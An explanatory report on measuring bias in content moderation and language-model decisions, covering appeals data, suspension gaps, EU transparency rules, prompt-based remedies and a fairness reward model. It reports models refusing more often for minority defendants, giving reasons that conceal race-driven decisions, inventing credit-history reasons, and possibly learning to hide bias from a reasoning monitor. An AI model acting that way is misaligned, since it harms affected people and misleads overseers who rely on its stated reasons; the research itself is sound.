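A written policy gives auditors a firmer standard than opinion for checking decisions, but the posts that break its rules are not always the ones that hurt people. Policies also change. In January 2025 Meta revised its rules on hateful conduct to allow claims that people are mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender. A model that removed such a post in December 2024 followed the policy, but removing the same post after the revision was an error, even though the effect on the people it describes was the same.

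Moderation rules vary widely within Reddit, where volunteer moderators run thousands of separate forums. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 forums. In one case, a bot enforcing a ban on transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". The removal was a mistake under the forum's own rule. If the comment had been a polite remark about being transgender, removing it would have followed the rule, and an audit against that rule would have found nothing unfair.

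Moderators who share a set of rules still disagree about how to apply them. About one in seven actions in the moderation logs was part of a dispute, in which at least two moderators made opposite decisions on the same item. Nearly half of the disputed actions involved a bot, typically one that removed a comment a human then restored. Disputes were relatively common over trolling and hate speech, where a moderator has to guess what the writer meant, and rare over spam and formatting.

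Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models a forum's description and rules, and asked them whether to approve or remove each comment. Llama 70B was best at predicting the final decision. On a measure where random guessing gets roughly 0.5 and perfect agreement gets 1, it scored 0.61 for comments that human moderators had not disputed and 0.51, barely better than guessing, for those they disagreed about.

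The researchers treated the last recorded action as the right answer. This is reasonable because moderators who reversed a colleague had on average 51 days more experience, but a model's decision can still be marked wrong because it matches the overruled moderator's. The forums had volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so disputes may be less common elsewhere.

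### What appeals reveal

In moderation, appeals come closest to a later event that corrects a decision, and there are enough of them to study. According to European Commission figures in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), users in the European Union contested about 165 million decisions with the platforms over two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them.

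The share of all removals that were wrong may not be 30%, because people who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't. Many users never appeal. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that platforms explain so little that users may not realise they have been moderated. Others may lack the time or the confidence to write a complaint in the platform's language.

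Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose using appeals as a minimum instead of an estimate. If R is the number of removals that a platform reversed and ε is the share of those reversals that were themselves mistaken, then F, the number of wrongful removals, satisfies

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

In one illustration, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. If it had promised that at most 3% of its removals would be wrong, it has broken the promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistaken. This holds no matter how unrepresentative the people who appealed were, because uncontested removals can only add to the number of errors.

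The same reasoning fails for a comparison between groups. Suppose a platform treats two groups equally, wrongly removing 100 posts by each. The first group appeals 40 of the removals, the second appeals 10, and every appeal succeeds. The records then show at least 40 errors against the first group and at least 10 against the second. This would suggest bias against the first group, although the second ended up worse off, with 90 posts still down compared with 60. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot evaluate discrimination". Their paper is theoretical and uses no platform's records.

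This calculation also counts a decision as wrong only when the platform's own reviewers find that it misapplied the platform's policy. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies set up under the EU's Digital Services Act reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Some appeals that platforms rejected therefore had merit, but 1,800 disputes from unusually persistent users are too few and too unrepresentative for comparing groups.

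People can report abusive posts against them that stay up. If the platform then removes a post under the same rule and on the same evidence, the report shows that moderation missed it. But a group whose members have given up on reporting will appear to suffer less abuse than it does.

### Unequal penalties under a neutral rule

Even a perfect count of removals for each group would not show whether a platform is biased, because groups may break the same rule at different rates. The best-known dispute about this concerns politics. American discrimination law mostly does not protect political opinion, but the same problem arises when inferring bias by race or religion.

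*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study that Mosleh and four co-authors published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the American election in October 2020, half with a hashtag for Trump and half with one for Biden. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

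The researchers then looked at what these users had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Critics often accuse fact-checkers of leaning left, so the researchers also collected ratings from ordinary people. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that this panel had 970 members, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, and that the researchers repeated the analysis using only the Republicans' ratings. Trump supporters shared more links to low-quality sites by every set of ratings. The typical Trump supporter shared four times as many such links as the typical Biden supporter, according to the balanced panel's ratings.

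David Rand reports results from simulations in *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), a collection of replies from scholars. A policy that responded only to the quality of the news people shared, without considering their politics, would still have suspended Trump supporters at much higher rates.

Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson of New York University explain in the same collection that many conservatives remain unconvinced because, if the people who classify misinformation are biased, enforcing their classification evenly passes the bias on. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a think tank, cites a 2023 survey in which 90% of misinformation experts leaned left. The Republican-only ratings are a strong answer to this objection, but they apply to whole sites, and a user can share an accurate story from a poor site.

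A harder objection is that nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended these accounts. Sharing links to untrustworthy sites may not have been the offence. During the nine months of the study, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. These accounts mostly shared right-wing content. The simulations show only that a neutral policy could have produced a large gap, and Mosleh and co-authors say their results do not rule out bias on Twitter's part.

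Suspension rates alone do not show whether a platform enforces its rules equally across groups. On one hypothetical platform, 20% of group A and 5% of group B break a rule, and the platform suspends all of them. On another, 20% of group A and 10% of group B break the rule, but the platform suspends every offender in group A and only half of those in group B. Both platforms suspend 20% of group A and 5% of group B, so telling them apart requires a count of the offenders who were not suspended.

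*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) studies Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users propose corrections to posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Users proposed 60% of the notes in the study on posts by Republicans and 40% on posts by Democrats. Among the 19,569 notes rated helpful, the split was 70% to 30%. If biased Democrats had been targeting Republicans, the requirement for cross-party agreement should have narrowed the gap, but the gap widened. A larger number of Republicans on X doesn't explain the gap either, since Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample.

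This is good evidence that posts by Republicans were misleading more often, at least in English between January 2023 and June 2024. The size of the difference is less certain because the researchers had to infer each author's party. They used two methods based on an account's connections, and when these disagreed or one was unavailable, they used GPT-4o mini to infer the party from the author's recent posts. The model could have classified an author as Republican because of a false claim about vaccines, which would exaggerate the gap. The two connection-based methods, each used alone, gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1, so the direction of the difference does not depend on the model.

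A news page's reputation for misinformation explains some of the differences in Facebook removals around the attack on the Capitol, and something else about the pages or Facebook's enforcement explains the rest. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) sorted news pages into five political categories. In each category, removals affected a larger share of audience engagement on pages with that reputation than on other pages. But among pages without it, the far left and far right had the highest removal rates.

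If a neutral rule does account for a gap between groups, the platform has a defence against a charge of disparate treatment, but the rule itself may still be unjustified. For example, a ban on a word that one community uses affectionately is much harder to justify than a ban on false medical advice, which is easy to defend even if one group breaks it more often.

### What platforms publish

The European Union requires the most detailed public records of moderation, but even these contain little information about which groups are affected. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms send their explanations for moderation decisions to a public database. Each entry lists the type of restriction, the reason for it and whether the decision was automated. Anna Lenhart of George Washington University points out in Jackson's collection that the entries include neither the posts nor the accounts. Nobody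 can therefore use the database to check whether a removal was right or whom it affected.

The language of the content is one of the few clues to which group a decision affects. *FairMon* (2026) presents a monitoring tool and applies it to the database's records of Google Play Store decisions from December 2025. The share of automated decisions varied with the language of the content and the day of the week. This variation is worth investigating, but more automation in a language does not mean that a higher share of its decisions were wrong.

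Platforms must also publish reports on the accuracy of their automated systems. A standard EU template requires figures for accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were right) and recall (the share of violating posts that the system removed), along with the method of calculation. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by official language. Agarwal and colleagues found that the rules do not define accuracy. A platform could have experts review a random sample of its decisions, or it could report the share of removals that it did not reverse on appeal. Under the second definition, a platform could raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any mistakes.

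A breakdown by official language also leaves out many of the people most at risk. It does not separate dialects, and Arabic, which millions of Europeans speak, is not an official EU language. Someone who writes in French about being Muslim is counted only in the total for French.

Researchers may learn more by asking for the underlying data. Since 29 October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study risks to people in the EU, including risks to freedom of expression and non-discrimination. A request could cover both posts that a platform removed and similar posts that it left up. However, a platform cannot provide an author's race or religion if it never recorded it. Lenhart also notes that the United States has no equivalent right of access.

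### Proposals for better measurement

Gordon and colleagues propose making the choice of raters explicit. Their system learns how each rater in a dataset tends to label comments. A moderator then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example half women and a quarter Black. The system draws matching raters from the data, predicts how each would label a new comment and combines the predictions. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, the juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed the decision on 14% of comments.

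The system predicted individual jurors' ratings better than a standard model did, with an average error of 0.62 points compared with 1.05. But its verdicts are still predictions of what real people would say, and they may be inaccurate for slang that became common after the ratings were collected. Someone must also decide who belongs on the jury. The system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. This helps identify fragile decisions, but it would also help a platform that wanted a particular result. Some users distrust any panel. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) reports that some participants assumed experts were liberal and juries of users were too tolerant of harmful content.

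A simpler step is to calculate the error rates separately under each group's labels and publish them all. In the invented example, readers would see both 2.4% and 14.9% and could judge how much the result depends on the raters. If one group fared worse under every set of labels, the finding would be hard to dismiss. When the labels give opposite results, as in the example, somebody still has to decide whose view should count. Dataset makers would also need enough raters from each group. In the larger set of posts that Sap and colleagues used, only two of the six raters for each post were Black.

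Having experts review a random sample of posts, whether or not anyone complained, solves the problem of who appeals. Platforms already check their systems this way, but comparing groups takes far larger samples. Suppose 5% of removals are wrong for one group and 7% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an auditor would need to review about 2,200 removed posts from each group. Samples of posts left up need to be even larger. If one in 1,000 is abusive, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten abusive posts, too few to compare any groups.

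Testing whether moderation is fair requires sampling both the posts moderators removed and the posts they left up. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) examined 48 removals of content from throwaway accounts, which people create for brief anonymous use. Moderators removed such content more often than content from identified accounts. The researchers found that the removed posts had broken the rules, and concluded that moderators treated both kinds of account alike. Checking only removed posts cannot establish that, because moderators might have left up posts from identified accounts that broke the same rules.

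Expert reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the system. If the reviewers learned the rules from the same training material as the people who labelled the model's examples, both groups may misread a dialect in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the reviewed sample would then show high accuracy and few appeals would succeed, so the two measures would seem to confirm each other.

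Paired tests, which compare a system's decisions on two posts, avoid the argument over labels as long as both posts should get the same decision. That condition held when Faisal and colleagues put the same statements into different dialects, but it fails for reclaimed slurs, where the right decision may depend on the author. A system that removed every post would also pass these tests.

Tests that use posts constructed by researchers measure how a model responds to those posts. They don't measure how often real users have posts removed. Outsiders can run these tests on an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, but without a platform's own prompt, policy and cut-off for removal, they are testing a different system from the one the platform uses.

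## Trials of remedies

### Leaving race out of the prompt

The simplest way to stop a language model from using someone's race is to leave it out of the prompt, and this often helps. When Bowen and colleagues withheld race, GPT-4 Turbo's unexplained surcharge for Black mortgage borrowers almost disappeared. On the Broward County data, withholding race halved the gap in GPT-3.5's false positive rates. But a real file usually contains proxies for race, and removing them all can be hard.

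A single line in a résumé can reveal race. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymised résumés saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and in the same two cities. When the prompt described a real company, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, even though the prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

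An employer could delete a line that suggests an applicant's race, but a court can't easily remove a defendant's way of speaking from a police report. Removing everything that correlates with race would also remove credit scores and criminal records, leaving the model with little information to base a decision on.

Withholding race can also make a model less accurate for some groups. Mallari and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted re-offending better for white and Hispanic defendants when the prompt stated their race, but not for Black defendants. Mistral NeMo's predictions for Hispanic defendants were worse when the prompt stated their race. A court that withheld race would therefore need to check the effect on each group separately.

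Withholding information about group identity often makes no sense in content moderation. A model can't judge a comment about Muslims without reading the word "Muslim", and whether a slur is abusive may depend on whether the author belongs to the group it names.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

Another remedy is to leave the information in and tell the model to ignore it. Bowen and colleagues reran their 6,000 mortgage prompts on GPT-4 Turbo with one sentence added before each of the two questions: "You should use no bias in making this decision." The gap in approvals between Black and white applicants, originally 8.5 percentage points, disappeared at every level of credit score. The gap in interest rates fell from 35 basis points to 14.

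The instruction lowered rates by about 11 basis points for white applicants and 32 for Black applicants. It narrowed the racial gap most where the gap had been widest. For an applicant with a credit score of 654, the estimates imply that the gap fell from 47 basis points to about 17.

A more legalistic instruction, to comply with "the Fair Lending Act and ECOA" (the Equal Credit Opportunity Act), worked less well. It removed about 70% of the approval gap, leaving roughly 2.5 percentage points, and about 30% of the rate gap, leaving roughly 25 basis points. Bowen and colleagues had suspected that such wording might be too detached from the decision itself.

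When asked directly whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, GPT-4 Turbo replied that it relied on "objective criteria and general principles of finance". Its decisions without the added instruction contradicted this, so such an assurance is weak evidence of how a model will decide.

These are good results for a short instruction, but the test applications stated the applicant's race. A lender's prompts would more likely contain a name or an address. An instruction to avoid bias may be less effective there, because the model has to detect that it is using a proxy for race before it can stop.

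Cook and Kazinnik object that such instructions may hide bias without removing it, because race seems to be deeply embedded in the models they studied. They compare the approach to asking a supplier for goods labelled "defect-free" without inspecting the factory. If an instruction reliably produced equal decisions, an applicant might not care whether bias remained inside the model. The objection matters more if the instruction stops working when the task or the wording changes, and later trials suggest that it can.

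### Success on Claude 2.0 and trouble elsewhere

The best-known instructions come from Tamkin and colleagues, who tried about ten on Claude 2.0. Some stressed that it was "really important" not to discriminate, and others asked the model to think aloud about avoiding bias before it answered. One of the best stated that discrimination was illegal. Another of the best stated that the personal details were there only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to imagine the same profile without them and make the decision it would have made then.

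These two instructions cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which would move an even chance of a favourable answer to about 54%. A model that gave everyone the same answer would score zero, so the researchers also checked how much the instructions changed the tested model's decisions. The new answers had a correlation of about 92% with the old ones, so the model still distinguished between cases much as before. The researchers had no correct answers to compare the new ones with.

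However, rewriting the questions in a different style, with no instruction about fairness, changed the discrimination score about as much as the choice of instruction did. And because Claude 2.0 had favoured women and non-white people, the instructions mostly removed those groups' advantage. Tamkin and colleagues leave others to decide when that is desirable.

Mallari and colleagues combined the two instructions and tried them on three other models, using the 1,000 Broward County defendants. The results varied by model:

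- GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same.
- Mistral NeMo became more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black defendants, with mixed results for Hispanic defendants.
- Llama 3.2 predicted re-offending far less often, which the researchers call "catastrophic", and became less accurate in almost every version of the test.

Fewer predictions of re-offending would mean fewer needless detentions, so some defendants would welcome Llama's change. But a model that always predicted no re-offending would be right for 52% of this sample and would also have no racial gap. An auditor who looked only at the gap could therefore judge a model fair when it had stopped distinguishing likely re-offenders from other defendants.

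The instruction also made the models refuse to answer more often, especially about Black and Hispanic defendants. GPT-4o explained its refusals at length, Llama refused briefly, and Mistral NeMo returned blank text. In one case GPT-4o wrote that it could not consider protected characteristics, and then that two prior convictions and a drug charge were not enough information to decide. If a court sent refused cases to a judge, the instruction meant to protect Black and Hispanic defendants might make them wait longer for a decision.

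### Three instructions for mortgage models

In November 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published a trial of instructions meant to stop models from using an applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy. They used the mortgage applications that differed only in the neighbourhood's income and share of minority residents. In one instruction, they told the model that the neighbourhood's make-up must not influence its decision or its reasons. In another, they told the model to act as a fair lending examiner and warned that using the neighbourhood would be illegal proxy discrimination. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model refused applications from minority neighbourhoods, averaged over five states and three groups.

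| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near zero | 1.8 |

No instruction helped all four models. The first instruction halved the gap in Llama 3.1 8B but slightly widened it in Qwen, while the examiner role widened Llama's gap and narrowed Qwen's. A third instruction, to make fair and unbiased decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. The examiner role tripled Mistral's gap, which had been almost zero, so adding an instruction as a precaution can widen a gap.

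The instructions also changed the reasons that models gave for refusals. Without an instruction, models gave the vague reason "Other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. This rose to 35 with the instruction to comply with the law and 29 with the examiner role. With the legal instruction, Qwen gave "Other" for 68% of refused applications in Black neighbourhoods of Illinois, compared with 42% for the same applications in white neighbourhoods. Applicants in the Black neighbourhoods therefore got fewer specific reasons that they could dispute or act on.

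Llama 3.1 8B began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods under all three instructions, including one to disregard the neighbourhood, although the prompt contained no credit history. The model may have replaced one explanation with another that sounds more respectable.

The trial may understate what instructions can do. Agarwal and colleagues put the instructions in the system message, the part of a prompt that sets general rules, and the unfamiliar prompt format might have made that message less effective than in normal use. The models were also much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo. Still, the change in Llama's refusals shows that the instructions affected at least one model.

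### Instructions that fail when the prompt changes

Karvonen and Marks tested whether an instruction that works in a simple prompt still works in a realistic one. They used a hiring task and four instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple prompts, all the models they tested treated Black and white candidates almost equally. The researchers then kept the instructions and added a real company's name, location and culture, taken from its careers page.

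When the prompt included a description of Meta, the gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so the models were probably not just responding to those phrases.

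Having the three commercial models reason in writing before answering eliminated the racial gap. The gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) An employer who tested only the first prompt before becoming more selective would have missed the gap.

Banks also change their lending criteria, and a court's prompt may grow as staff add local rules. The hiring results are a strong reason to test the exact prompt in use and to repeat the test whenever anyone edits it, though they don't show which group a lending model would favour after such a change. Karvonen and Marks had more consistent success by changing the models' activations.

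In content moderation, *When to Invoke* (2026) argues that adding a fairness instruction to every post uses extra computing for limited gains, and that a system should first identify the posts where unfairness is likely. That would save computing, but the first step could miss the posts that the model misreads.

None of these trials of instructions tested a model newer than mid-2025. Current models may follow such instructions better. They may also have less bias to correct, since Vohra and Ravikiran's 2026 test found only small differences between Black and white names. Even so, an instruction tested only on older models may not be safe to add to a current one.

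### A second model that scores the reasoning

Hall and colleagues had a model generate many chains of thought about the same case. A separate, smaller model, which they call a Fairness Reward Model, scored each chain for fairness, and chains with higher scores had more influence over the decision.

To train it, they needed many examples of fair and unfair reasoning, so they took 4,395 questions from BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a public test of social bias. A typical question describes two people who differ in, say, religion, and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. A model that picks one anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Four Llama models answered each question many times, producing about 255,000 reasoning steps.

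GPT-4o-mini then labelled every step. It marked 53,500 as biased because they used a stereotype or made assumptions about someone from their group, and 201,500 as unbiased. Hall and colleagues trained a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to predict these labels. For a step z, the model produces a number f(z), and a standard function σ converts this into a score between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a step labelled unbiased and y = 0 for one labelled biased, training minimises

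loss = −Σ [y × log σ(f(z)) + (1 − y) × log(1 − σ(f(z)))]

The formula penalises confident mistakes most. If GPT-4o-mini labelled a step biased, a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while a score of 0.2 adds 0.22.

When a new case arrives, a language model writes 32 chains of thought, each ending in an answer. The score of chain k is the average over its T steps:

r(k) = [σ(f(z₁)) + … + σ(f(z_T))] / T

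The scores then become weights, which add up to 1 across all the chains:

w(k) = exp(r(k)/τ) / Σ exp(r(j)/τ), with the sum running over every chain j

The decision is the answer whose chains have the largest total weight. The temperature, τ, controls how much fairness counts. A very high τ gives every chain nearly the same weight, as in an ordinary majority vote, while a very low τ gives almost all the weight to the chain with the highest score.

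Take the two chains about the 21-year-old Black defendant, the first of which answered "low risk" and the second "high risk". In the second chain, the step that linked his race to re-offending scored 0.41, two steps about his record and charge scored 0.89 each, and the conclusion scored 0.60. The average is 0.699. The first chain averaged 0.931. At a temperature of 0.2, which Hall and colleagues used for most tests, their weights are:

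- First chain: exp(0.931/0.2) / [exp(0.931/0.2) + exp(0.699/0.2)] = 0.76
- Second chain: 1 − 0.76 = 0.24

One chain like the first therefore counts as much as about 3.2 chains like the second. If all 32 chains were of these two kinds, eight fair ones would outweigh 24 biased ones. At a temperature of 0.8, the weights would be much closer, at 0.57 and 0.43.

The example also shows that the reward model checks for prejudice but not for factual errors. The step in the first chain that wrongly treated the defendant as a juvenile scored 0.90. The model can therefore favour a chain that is wrong about the defendant.

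### Results for re-offending and moderation

Hall and colleagues trained the reward model once and used it on tasks it had not been trained on. On the Broward County data, it reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% without lowering accuracy. On Civil Comments, it narrowed gaps by up to 40% and raised accuracy by about four percentage points. In these tests, a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote the chains.

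The largest equalized odds gap was between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims. It started above 60 points and fell by more than ten, but most of it remained, so a platform could hardly call the result fair.

An ordinary majority vote over the same 32 chains made this gap slightly wider than using a single chain. Voting can widen a gap because it amplifies whichever decision the chains already tend to make. Suppose, for example, that each chain has a 60% chance of removing a harmless comment about Muslims and a 40% chance of removing a harmless comment about Christians. With one chain, the false positive rates differ by 20 points. With a vote over 32 chains, and ties settled by a coin toss, the rates become about 87% and 13%, a difference of 74 points.

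Voting can also narrow a gap. If the model had a 40% chance of removing a harmless comment from the first group and a 20% chance for the second, the vote would remove about 13% of the first group's harmless comments and almost none of the second's. More reasoning therefore makes a model more consistent, but whether it also makes the model fairer depends on whether these chances are above or below 50%.

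Hall and colleagues also compared their method with an instruction to make "fair, objective assessments" based only on relevant information. The instruction improved fairness on some tasks but substantially reduced accuracy.

Results were mixed when Mistral 7B, another company's model, wrote the chains about Broward defendants. Compared with a majority vote, the reward model increased accuracy by more than 10% and narrowed the equalized odds gap. False alarms became more equal between Black and white defendants, but the gap in true positive rates, the chance of catching those who did re-offend, grew. A court concerned mainly with needless detention might accept this trade-off, but the equalized odds gap doesn't show it because it combines both rates into one figure.

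The temperature also affects the results. For Mistral, Hall and colleagues used 0.01, which bases the decision almost entirely on the highest-scoring chains. With the small Llama model, a temperature that low narrowed the gaps further for defendants but not for online comments. Anyone adopting the method would have to choose a temperature using local cases with known outcomes, which for bail are affected by selective labels.

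### How good the fairness scores are

The reward model learned from GPT-4o-mini's labels, so Hall and colleagues checked that model's judgment against labels that three of them gave to 100 steps. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels on 75% of steps, while the humans matched one another on 88%. Both figures are inflated because most steps are unbiased, and two raters who usually answer "unbiased" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.61 between humans and only 0.23 between GPT-4o-mini and a human.

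GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrongly marked a step as biased merely because it named a group, even when the step only repeated the question. It also missed prejudice that was implied or took the form of invented details about a person.

The reward model seems to have learned some of this. Two reasoning chains about a Black defendant both included the claim that Black defendants re-offend more often. In one, the model set the claim aside and answered "low risk", while in the other it used the claim and answered "high risk". The chains scored 0.744 and 0.745, so the method did not distinguish between them, partly because the average gives every step equal weight, whether or not it affected the answer.

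In moderation, a penalty for naming groups could cause a different kind of harm, because a reasoning chain for removing an abusive post usually has to name whom the post demeans. For the sarcastic comment about white heterosexual men, the chain for keeping it scored 0.94 and the chain for removing it scored 0.78, which gives "keep" more than twice the weight. If this happens often, the method would protect harmless posts about minorities partly by leaving up more abuse of them. The overall gains in accuracy suggest this is not the main effect, but an auditor should check for it.

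### Bias that the reasoning does not mention

The method can act only on prejudice that appears in the text. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that it is less likely to detect bias that shows up only in statistics. This limitation is more serious if models often discriminate without writing anything that reveals it.

Karvonen and Marks studied models that gave Black or female job candidates significantly more interviews. They searched the models' written reasoning for any mention of race or gender, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, on 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent race or gender had reversed the decision. That reasoning never mentioned race or gender either. The model gave ordinary professional reasons both for accepting a candidate and for rejecting the same candidate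 under another name.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable in hard math problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer. A résumé, like a bail file or a loan application, can support several plausible decisions, so the model can justify whichever one it gives.

If none of the 32 chains mentioned race, the reward model would have nothing to penalise and would score them all similarly. The weighted vote would then amount to an ordinary majority vote, which can widen a gap. The method probably works best on models whose reasoning is openly prejudiced, as the small Llama model's was when it cited a defendant's race as a reason for calling him high risk. A more polished model might discriminate just as much without mentioning race, and still get high scores.

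Hall and colleagues suggest using the scores to train the models that make the decisions. This could teach a model to reason more fairly, or it could teach the model to stop mentioning race while still responding to it, since either change would raise its score. A paired test of the final decisions could distinguish the two, because it doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning.
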